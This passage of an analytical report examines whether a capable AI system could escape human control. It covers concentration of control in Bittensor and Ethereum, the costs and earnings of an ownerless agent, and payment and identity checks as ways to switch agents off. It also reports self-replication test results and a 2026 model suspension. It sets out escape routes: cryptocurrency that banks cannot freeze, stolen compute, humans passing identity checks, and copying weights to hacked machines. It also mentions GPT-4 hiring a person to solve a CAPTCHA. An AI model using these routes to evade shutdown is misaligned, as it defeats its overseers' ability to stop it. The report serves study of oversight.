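The coefficient is also only as accurate as the list of parties used to calculate it. In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the development of Ethereum, announced that it was staking about 70,000 ether. At Ethereum's minimum of 32 ether per validator, one owner could run nearly 2,200 validators with that amount. Hardware counts can also mislead. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that io.net, a network that rents out graphics chips, lists 327,000 devices, a figure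 inflated by fake sign-ups. On a typical day 2,000 to 7,000 of them are active.

### What gathers control and what spreads it

A network becomes more concentrated when large validators earn a higher rate on their stake than small ones. Paying validators in proportion to their stake doesn't by itself have this effect. If every validator earns 10% a year and adds it to its stake, one with 30% of the total still has 30% a decade later. If that validator earned 15% a year while the others earned 10%, its share would reach 40% in ten years. Large operators may well earn a higher rate, because they can spread the cost of engineers, security and spare machines over more stake.

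Most token holders don't want to run a validator, so they delegate their stake to somebody who does, and a well-known validator is the easy choice. Bittensor is the largest decentralised AI network by market value. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reports that the company Yuma has over $200 million staked there. That is about 6% of what all Bittensor's tokens were worth in March 2026. Yuma belongs to the investment group DCG, and Fortune (2025) counts DCG's founder, Barry Silbert, among the network's influential backers.

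Many networks also start out concentrated because they give or sell tokens to founders and investors before anyone else can get them. Bittensor did not distribute tokens this way, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, although people who joined early competed with fewer others for the tokens it paid out. Shared hosting is harder to see in the figures, because operators who have never met may all pick the same cheap cloud company.

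Other forces spread control out again. When large operators leave Bitcoin, the network automatically makes mining easier, which attracts replacements. Wu calculates that 11 listed mining companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, power that could have supported 10 to 16% of Bitcoin's computing capacity. Bitcoin's total capacity still reached record levels in late 2025, though it fell by roughly 8% the next quarter. In proof-of-stake networks, delegators can move their stake if they dislike what a validator does.

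Whole projects can leave too. SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol completed a $7.5 billion merger in mid-2024, but by October 2025 Ocean Protocol had withdrawn in a dispute over about $84 million in tokens.

### How Bittensor scores work and pays for it

Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a network that launched in 2021. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor's token, TAO, was worth about $3.4 billion in total in March 2026. The network consisted of 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Each subnet has up to 256 participants, divided into miners, who do the work, and validators, who score it.

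Bittensor pays its participants by creating new TAO. For years, 41% of a subnet's payment went to miners, 41% to validators and those who delegate to them, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change the split within limits, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

The scoring rule, called Yuma Consensus, gives large holders most of the influence. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out how it works:

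1. Each validator gives each miner a score.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support. This becomes the miner's ceiling.
3. It cuts any score above the ceiling down to the ceiling.
4. It adds up the scores, weighting each by the validator's stake.
5. It divides the miners' share of the new tokens in proportion to these totals.

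If *Sᵢ* is validator *i*'s share of the stake, *Wᵢⱼ* is its score for miner *j*, and *Cⱼ* is the miner's ceiling, then the miner's total is

*Rⱼ* = Σ *Sᵢ* × min(*Wᵢⱼ*, *Cⱼ*)

Suppose three validators hold 60, 25 and 15% of the stake and score a miner 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The two validators that rated the miner highly hold only 40% of the stake, so the ceiling is 0.2 and the miner's total is 0.2. If the largest validator had given it zero, the miner would have earned nothing.

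The ceiling is meant to prevent a minority of validators from overpaying their friends, but it also lets validators with more than half the stake cut off any miner's income in that subnet. Smaller validators have little reason to resist, because a validator earns more when its scores agree with the stake-weighted majority.

### Measured concentration

Lui and Sun examined records of 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together form a majority.

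These percentages are less informative than they look. Lui and Sun count 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in some subnets, far more than there are places, so most of those wallets must have joined and left during the two years. Even one per cent of 10,000 wallets is 100. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Lui and Sun also calculate, is a better guide to the number of parties. It is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, so it is 1 if one party holds everything and 0.1 if ten hold equal amounts. The median for stake was 0.089, about what 11 equal holders would produce. Six of those 11 would make a majority. If the holdings were unequal, fewer could make a majority, but two could not, because two wallets with half the stake between them would make the index at least 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

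American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18, about twice the median subnet's level. But that threshold is meant for judging whether companies can raise prices, and a handful of holders is few enough for a government to pursue if it can identify them.

The records give little evidence that growth makes concentration worse. Subnets with more wallets were less concentrated, and so were older ones, with the index levelling off at about 0.08 after six months. The payment scheme helps explain why. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets by earnings received about 24% of the rewards, far less than the top holders' share of the stake. Most new tokens therefore went to people outside the richest group, many of them miners, and would have spread the stake if those people had kept them.

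Stake predicted miners' rewards much better than performance did. The correlation with rewards was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and only 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. If the network rewards miners for their stake more than their work, concentration could hold back its capability. But the performance score measures how much validators agree about a miner, and nobody checked it against an independent test of the miner's work.

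Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at that of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their simulation, it then took about 20% of wallets to form a majority, instead of 1 or 2%. A large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets, unless the network made splitting expensive or checked who owned the wallets.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have some interest in how Bittensor looks. Their data end the day before an upgrade that changed how subnets are funded. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how much each subnet received. A subnet's funding now depends largely on how much TAO people stake in it.

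### Who can halt Bittensor

Halting Bittensor's blockchain doesn't require a stake in its token, TAO. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved nodes can produce blocks or make them final, and that holding TAO doesn't earn anyone a place among them. Blockworks reports that one organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs those nodes. Employees of another organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, hold three keys, two of which are needed to upgrade or pause the chain.

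The Nakamoto coefficient for halting the chain is therefore one if we count organisations and two if we count keyholders. Spreading the stake evenly among a million people would not change either number.

The Opentensor Foundation used this power in July 2024, when a thief stole roughly 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, from users' wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's own timeline. The theft began at 7:06 in the evening, the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The chain was still halted about 35 hours later.

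This is strong evidence for the chokepoint view, since one organisation stopped a supposedly decentralised AI network within 15 minutes of noticing a problem. But the halt only stopped transactions on the blockchain. Bittensor's miners work off the chain, on their own machines, so a miner could have kept running a model, at least until the lack of pay made it pointless. Anyone who needed to stop a particular model would still have had to reach the machines running it.

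Bittensor's formal governance has become less decentralised in one respect. Under an earlier design that Bittensor documented, proposals also needed approval from a Senate of large stakeholders. Bittensor's *Governance* states that the developers have since removed the voting code and that no on-chain voting takes place.

They plan to replace it. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) requires two of the three keyholders to approve a change, which up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would then review. With all 32 seats filled, 17 votes against would cancel the change and 24 in favour would bring it in at once. Otherwise it would take effect after one to two days. An emergency pause that went through this process could be much slower than the one in 2024.

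A separate plan to choose block producers by stake would matter more, because no foundation could then put all of them behind a firewall. Bittensor's list of upgrades up to October 2026 includes neither change.

### Covenant AI's departure

In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, which Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called "decentralization theatre". Dare accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on it. According to Unchained, Dare also accused Steeves of effectively controlling the three keys.

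Steeves denied most of this. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports him saying that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in subnets that were no longer running. He said this affected the subnets' funding just as anyone else's sale would, and put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim about the keys.

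Outsiders can't settle that claim, because the Opentensor Foundation does not disclose who holds the keys. Steeves stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026 and now works for the Rao Foundation, which runs the block-producing nodes. In June he published an essay conceding that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is. According to TAO Daily's summary, *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he and a small group of engineers decide the network's direction because AI moves too fast for democratic decisions. Dare was therefore right that control is centralised, whether or not Steeves abused it.

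Even on Steeves's account, a large enough holder can put pressure on a project without any special keys. A subnet's funding depends on what people stake in it, so the holder can cut that funding by selling. The announcement also lowered the price of TAO from $338 to $285 within two hours, so everyone the network paid in TAO earned less, including people who had no part in the dispute. The finished Covenant-72B model was unaffected because its weights were already public.

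### Ethereum's longer record

Ethereum has run since 2015, and two attempts to interfere with activity on it are relevant to this question.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. In that time Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and in July most of the network's operators installed the software.

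Nobody could order Ethereum's operators to upgrade their software. Barry, writing on the blog of the Stellar blockchain's foundation, notes that on networks that rely on mining, as Ethereum then did, operators often make such decisions implicitly, by upgrading, and the network moves with them. A minority refused and kept running the old software as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

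Supporters of the chokepoint view can cite the fork as proof that people can undo what happens on a decentralised network when enough of them want to. But the fork took weeks and a public argument, and it depended on the attacker being unable to move the money yet. An AI agent that could move its money and copy itself elsewhere would have been harder to stop. The fork also didn't remove the original record, which survives because some operators chose to keep it.

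The other case began in August 2022, when the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides who paid whom. The following month Ethereum replaced mining with validators, many of whom took ready-made blocks from specialised builders through intermediaries called relays. Several large relays refused blocks containing transactions with the sanctioned addresses, and for a time in late 2022 most new blocks came through such relays. This gave a few companies that were not validators influence over what most validators published.

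Block producers who excluded Tornado Cash transactions could delay its users but could not shut them out. If a share *c* of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits on average for 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) blocks. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so a transaction excluded from 80% of blocks waits about a minute, and one excluded from 99% waits about 20 minutes. It would never go through only if every producer excluded it, or if a majority excluded it and also rejected other producers' blocks. Hu and Rong note that Tornado Cash's contracts kept running in the meantime.

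The case supports the decentralisation view more than the chokepoint view, at least for a simple program that can tolerate a delay. An AI agent that has to pay its host by a deadline might be more vulnerable. Some of Ethereum's developers still regard the problem as unsolved. *The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum*, a proposal by several Ethereum projects, lists censorship and the concentration of block builders among the network's challenges. It proposes encrypting transactions while they wait to be included in a block.

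### Dependencies outside the validator set

Relays have power over a network but do not appear in any count of validators. The table lists other such parties that a decentralised AI agent may depend on.

| Party | What it could withdraw | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| TEE maker | Its confirmation that a chip is genuine | The present copy keeps running, but new hosts may be unable to prove that they are safe |
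| Cloud host | The machine | Copies on that host stop |
| Stablecoin issuer | The use of its tokens | The agent cannot spend money held in them |
| Exchange | Trade between tokens and ordinary money | Hosts have trouble paying their bills out of token income |
| Core developers | Maintenance of the software | Flaws stay open, or operators move to another team's version |
| Foundation | Grants and, on some networks, special keys | Development slows, or the whole network halts |

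TEE makers may be the hardest of these to replace. A TEE can prove that it is running the expected code only if the chip's maker vouches for the chip. If thousands of independent hosts all used chips from the same company, they could have a Nakamoto coefficient of one at this layer. The maker could not normally stop a copy of the agent that was already running, but it could make moving to another trusted host much harder.

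In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud business took down the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood within minutes. Wu notes that Bitcoin and Ethereum stayed up through every cloud outage that year. A blockchain can therefore keep running while the companies that most people, and probably most agents, use to reach it go down.

Most agents that pay for things on a blockchain use stablecoins, especially USDC, because they need predictable prices. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address, and in 2022 it froze those at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses. An agent could hold ether or bitcoin instead, but the price could fall just before its rent was due.

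Exchanges matter because token income pays for much of the hardware. Wu reports that Chutes, Bittensor's leading subnet, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. Even if its operators also received all the customers' money, at least 95% of their income would come from tokens. If the main exchanges stopped trading TAO, many operators might leave without any government having to find them.

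The theft that led to Bittensor's 2024 halt began when somebody uploaded a malicious version of the network's standard software package to the public site where users download it. The package stole users' keys. Everyone who relied on it was exposed, however widely the stake was spread. Since Bittensor's code is open source, another team could maintain it if the developers stopped, but users would have to decide whom to trust.

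### Capability, age and funding

If capability itself concentrates a network, the more capable AI networks should be in fewer hands than others of the same age and similar funding. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Lui and Sun relate concentration to the number of wallets and to age, but they don't measure what each subnet's models can do. They also don't separate the effects of size and age, although older subnets have had more time to gain wallets.

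The training runs spread across distant machines also give no support to the idea that a better model needs tighter control. The run for Covenant-72B, the most capable of the four main models, was open to anyone with the expensive hardware it needed, while Pluralis kept the power to end its much smaller run. But four projects with different aims are too few to establish a trend.

Comparing Ethereum with Bittensor seems to favour the chokepoint view, since a single organisation can halt Bittensor, which does AI work, but not Ethereum. However, Ethereum is more than five years older, which may also explain the difference. Steeves appeals to age too, pointing out that Bitcoin's creator ran it centrally for its first two and a half years. By that standard Bittensor is late, since it launched in January 2021, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, and Steeves's target for full decentralisation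 is around December 2027, almost seven years later.

His other reason, that AI changes too quickly for a vote, is the best argument here for a causal link between capability and central control. A network that has to redesign its incentives every few weeks may well do better under a small team than under thousands of voters. But the team that controls changes to the rules would not also have to run every node that produces blocks, so Bittensor could keep making decisions quickly and still become much harder to halt.

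## Can a capable AI system keep itself running?

An agent with no owner must pay its own running costs, even on a network that nobody can halt. It needs a machine to run on, an income to pay for it, accounts for earning and spending, and a way to restart after losing any of these. Current systems are much closer to meeting some of these needs than others.

### The hardware for one copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of one chip, or of several chips joined by fast links. An open-weight model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 1 byte each, takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model with about 78 gigabytes to spare.

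*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or $480 to $768 a day. Eight H200s, which are newer and have more memory, probably cost somewhat more.

The cost varies widely by model. Qwen3.8, an open-weight model that Artificial Analysis ranked among the strongest in September 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. It would need three of these servers at 1 byte per parameter, and more than one even at half a byte. Air and colleagues ran a much smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

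Open-weight models can perform nearly as well as the best models on long professional tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 such tasks, the open-weight Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 43.4%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The top score was 45.9%.

Long jobs need more memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token of text it has read, in the same chips' memory as its weights. If each token took 78 kilobytes, the spare 78 gigabytes would hold a million tokens, enough for one job with a million tokens of history or ten jobs with 100,000 each. An agent that works for weeks must therefore either rent more memory or summarise its history, which risks losing something important.

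Ten agents on the same server can share one set of weights, which cuts the rent for each to between $2 and $3.20 an hour. Running on separate servers would make the agents harder to stop, but they would have to pay for memory to hold the weights on each one.

The next table shows how the bill grows with the number of servers. The power figures are based on the H100's consumption and exclude networking and cooling.

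| Servers | Chips | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 kilowatts | $175,000–280,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 10 megawatts | $175–280 million |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 megawatts | $17.5–28 billion |

The chokepoint argument is weak against a single copy, which is one customer renting one server that draws about as much power as four electric kettles. It is much stronger against 100,000 servers, which would need nearly all the power of New Carlisle, the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks. A thousand servers spread over a hundred hosts would attract little attention at any one site, but somebody would have to pay at least $480,000 a day for them, so money would probably limit such a population before visibility did.

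### What agents can earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives the best evidence on whether agents could earn that kind of money. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs, including 3D design, video, architecture and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, freelancers on Upwork supplied each client's brief and files, their own finished work, its price and the hours it took. The average project was worth $632.60, but half were worth $200 or less. Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects they accept.

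When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, a figure people still quote. By July 2026, the best rate was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase may be due to the newer models having larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it.

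RLI does not report a profit, but the budgets allow a rough estimate if we assume that every accepted project pays the average price and that the agent spends its whole budget on every attempt.

| Agent | Accepted | Expected income per attempt | Maximum budget | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 | −$14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | $3 |
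| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | −$50 |

If the agents spent their full budgets, Fable 5 would earn almost twice as much per attempt as Opus 4.8 but still lose money, because its budget is three times as large. The real costs were lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough for most projects to finish within them. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $100 per attempt. But if the accepted projects were mostly $200 ones, it could spend only about $32 per attempt before losing money. We can't say whether any of the agents would have made a profit without knowing what they spent and which projects they completed.

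RLI also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Its designers excluded work that involves dealing directly with clients, and an agent doesn't have to find a client or win the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

Agents would also have trouble judging whether their work is good enough to submit. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%, so the humans rejected more than half of the work the judge approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who regularly did this.

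If an agent rented an eight-chip server, took on only $200 projects and succeeded as often as Fable 5, it would need to attempt 15 to 24 projects a day to cover the rent. This estimate is generous to the agent, because Fable 5 is a closed model and Scale Labs lists no score for any open-weight model.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that an agent can specialise in whatever work pays and need not be profitable all the time. RLI gives some support to the point about specialising, since the early successes clustered in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing, logos and reports. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also cites a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a single older chip for that week would have cost $168 to $336, so a small model might just have covered that cost. The eight-chip server would have cost at least $3,360. These earnings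 come from one developer's own account of a single week.

Trading is another possible source of income, but the evidence for it is poor. According to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*, researchers looked at more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency and found no clear sign that most of the platforms' agents traded on their own. Buyers of the projects' tokens lost a combined $191.7 million.

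### Simulated businesses

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues complained that no good test counted both what an agent earns and what it costs to run. Newer tests come closer to doing this. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), eight models each took a turn running a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, while other AI agents ran the farms, the shops and a rival roaster. Each firm started with $7,000, paid daily costs, lost stock that went stale, and left the market if its cash fell below zero. The researchers measured the roaster's net income and separately recorded the real cost of running the model. The figures are averages over three runs.

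| Who ran the roaster | Simulated net income | Real cost of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | $3,559 | $60 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $3,163 | None |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | $2,644 | $38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | $2,471 | $2 |
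| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $20 |

Nearly every model earned far more than it cost to run, but that profit depends on the size of the business, which the designers chose. If everything in the business were a hundred times smaller and the models cost the same to run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would make a profit of $117, GPT-6 Astra $28 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $23, while Claude Opus 5.5 would lose $100. An agent in a small business could therefore do almost as well with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a very cheap model, as with GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best.

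The open-weight models, which no company can withdraw, did about as well as the fixed rules. Two of the three earned less than the rules, and the third, Kimi, earned more by a margin that was small compared with how much the rules' results varied between runs. Being able to run a model without anyone's permission doesn't help an agent much if a simple program can do about as well as the model.

In the other simulations, too, agents can make money but often manage it badly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested agents on simulated food wholesalers, where a decision might do no damage until months later.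 Training made an agent better at keeping its commitments to customers and reduced the number of quarters with severe losses, but it was unclear whether profits rose. The agent still made mistakes in purchasing and handling cash. Avoiding severe losses may still matter more than raising profits for an agent with no owner to rescue it from bankruptcy.

A self-funding agent also has to know what a job will cost before it quotes a price. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that models consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use on programming tasks. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which often peaked at a moderate cost. The models in that study are about a year old, so newer ones may budget better.

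### Payments and identity checks as a lever

An agent that earns enough to keep itself running still has to receive the money and spend it. Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this gives governments a way to control agents after their developers have released them. The post appeared in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views.

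Denton's argument closely follows the one for governing compute. Payments are easy to measure, and most go through a few large companies that can see and refuse them. Banks already do this to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. Governments could require people to register any wallet that an agent controls, limit how much it can spend, flag unusual payments, and prepare to cut off an agent in an emergency. Withdrawing access to the financial system would work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". These limits, unlike a ban on building agents, would be easy to loosen if agents turned out to be harmless.

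Payment companies do well on the first two parts of the test for a chokepoint, because they are easy to identify and already obey governments. The third part is whether an agent can replace them before it fails, which cryptocurrency might allow. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold and send cryptocurrency without a bank checking who they are. They write that accounts on a blockchain "can never be frozen", so there may be no practical way to stop a harmful agent's payments even after someone notices them.

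That is too strong as a general claim, since Circle can freeze its stablecoins and has done so. Marino and Juels also accept that governments can exert some control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, but note that some exchanges barely check their customers and some countries don't require checks. Denton recognises the problem but thinks most economic activity still passes through the regulated system at some point, and that enforcement can work without being perfect.

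An agent may not need ordinary money if it can buy what it needs with cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists companies that already sell access to models for cryptocurrency, along with new cloud services that accept it. A bank can't stop an agent that pays this way, but these companies still can, and a government can order them to refuse a customer whatever currency the customer uses.

Researchers at IC3, a group of universities that studies cryptocurrency, reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 survey. According to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, they rejected claims that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) names Ari Juels, who also helped to write the warning about agents with cryptocurrency, as one of the survey's two editors. The two positions are compatible,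 because a wallet can protect an agent's money from a bank but doesn't give the agent a machine to run on, customers or good judgement.

Identity checks can also fail because a person can pass them on an agent's behalf. Denton mentions that in 2023 GPT-4 hired someone online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Agents also increasingly act for people who have their own accounts. A journalist's agent once spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation, and a payment company might not have been able to tell that purchase from one the journalist had made. Separate rules for agents would work only if companies could tell which customers were agents.

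Making the checks stricter may not solve this. Hu and Fangting imagine a contest between people who require every agent to have a human owner and people who try to evade the rule. Each stricter check makes a verified identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one. In the last stage, an agent complies with every rule by presenting an owner who doesn't exist. This is fiction and shows only how such rules might fail. Still, faking an identity takes time and money, and an agent that has to do so for each new account will replace lost accounts more slowly.

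Payment and identity checks seem likely to limit how large a population of agents could grow. They are less likely to stop a single agent with a cheap model and a helpful human. They don't stop an agent that steals its computing power, because it doesn't pay rent or open an account.

### Setting up again on another machine

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether models can carry out the steps needed to set up copies of themselves. These steps include obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. AISI tests each step separately in a sealed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud companies. A model that fails a necessary step probably can't replicate itself, but a model might also pass every test and still be unable to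 combine the steps.

Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A model could still succeed in far fewer than 60% of full attempts to replicate. If an attempt took four steps and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). AISI judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had difficulty getting and keeping access to new computing resources. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

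That report came out in December 2025. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade published a test of the whole sequence. They instructed an agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so agents running on closed models copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. The results exclude runs in which the model refused to try.

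| Agent's model | Chips that the copy needs | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 2 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

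These results are a large advance on tests of separate steps, but the conditions were easy. Air and colleagues built the target computers, gave each one a simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and told the agent which computer to attack. They acknowledge that few computers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and that finding one an agent could break into, which they did not test, would probably be the hardest part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into a real company's systems, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines.

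Copying also became less reliable with each generation. When a copy of Qwen3.5-122B attacked another computer, it produced a working copy in 9% of runs, and a copy of that copy did so in 6%. Together with the original's 19%, these rates give roughly a one in a thousand chance of reaching a third copy if each agent has only one try. The targets differed, so the decline may not mean that the copies were worse. An agent that could try repeatedly would do much better, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice the agent.

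The 1.05-trillion-parameter model might be better than these smaller ones at finding a new machine, but far fewer machines could run it.

### Has income or persistence grown faster than cost?

Between RLI's launch and July 2026, the best agent's acceptance rate rose about sixfold, while its maximum budget rose fivefold. If every accepted project paid the average price, the best agent at launch would have earned 53 cents per dollar of its maximum budget. Fable 5, the newest model and the one with the highest acceptance rate, would have earned 67 cents, and Opus 4.8 would have earned $1.05. These ratios could differ if based on actual spending, but they give little reason to think that income has grown much faster than cost.

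The gains in setting up copies are clearer because the hardware required did not increase. Over nine months, Claude models' success rate at copying the same Qwen model rose from 6% to 81% of runs. Qwen3.6-35B has as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B and runs on the same single chip, but it produced four working copies while its predecessor produced none, though four successes could be partly luck. The even smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, so better replication does not always require more hardware.

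As AI systems have become more capable, their ability to set up copies of themselves, at least on easy targets, has grown faster than the cost of running those copies. Their ability to earn money has not clearly outpaced that cost. The first agents to last for long without an owner will probably run small, cheap models, use stolen computing power, or depend on money that somebody gave them. A frontier-sized model that covers its running costs with income from ordinary customers still looks further off.

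## Do people who can switch a system off do so in time?

For now, the most capable AI systems run on machines whose owners can stop them. Several events in 2026 tested whether those owners, or governments with authority over them, would do so quickly enough.

### From a chokepoint to a shutdown

A chokepoint gives somebody the means to stop a system. Stopping it in time takes five further steps:

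1. Somebody notices that the system is doing something dangerous.
2. Somebody decides that the danger justifies stopping it.
3. That person has the authority to stop it, or persuades someone who has.
4. Somebody accepts the cost, such as lost revenue or delayed research.
5. The stop takes effect before the harm happens.

The delays add up, so the slowest step matters most. If it takes eight days to notice a problem, an hour to decide and a minute to cut the power, a faster power switch saves almost no time. Arguments about chokepoints mostly concern the third and fifth steps. Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* concentrates on the others. Deleting a model's files is easy, but people first have to realise that the model is dangerous and then want to delete it.

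### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

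The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new ones started on another Anthropic model, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). About 24 hours after the order arrived, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that both models were off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

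In response to one letter, a single company withdrew one of the world's most capable models from public use within a day. This is the clearest support from 2026 for the chokepoint view.

It is less clear that the government was right to act. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in finding this, but if the finding is correct, the order removed one source of an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

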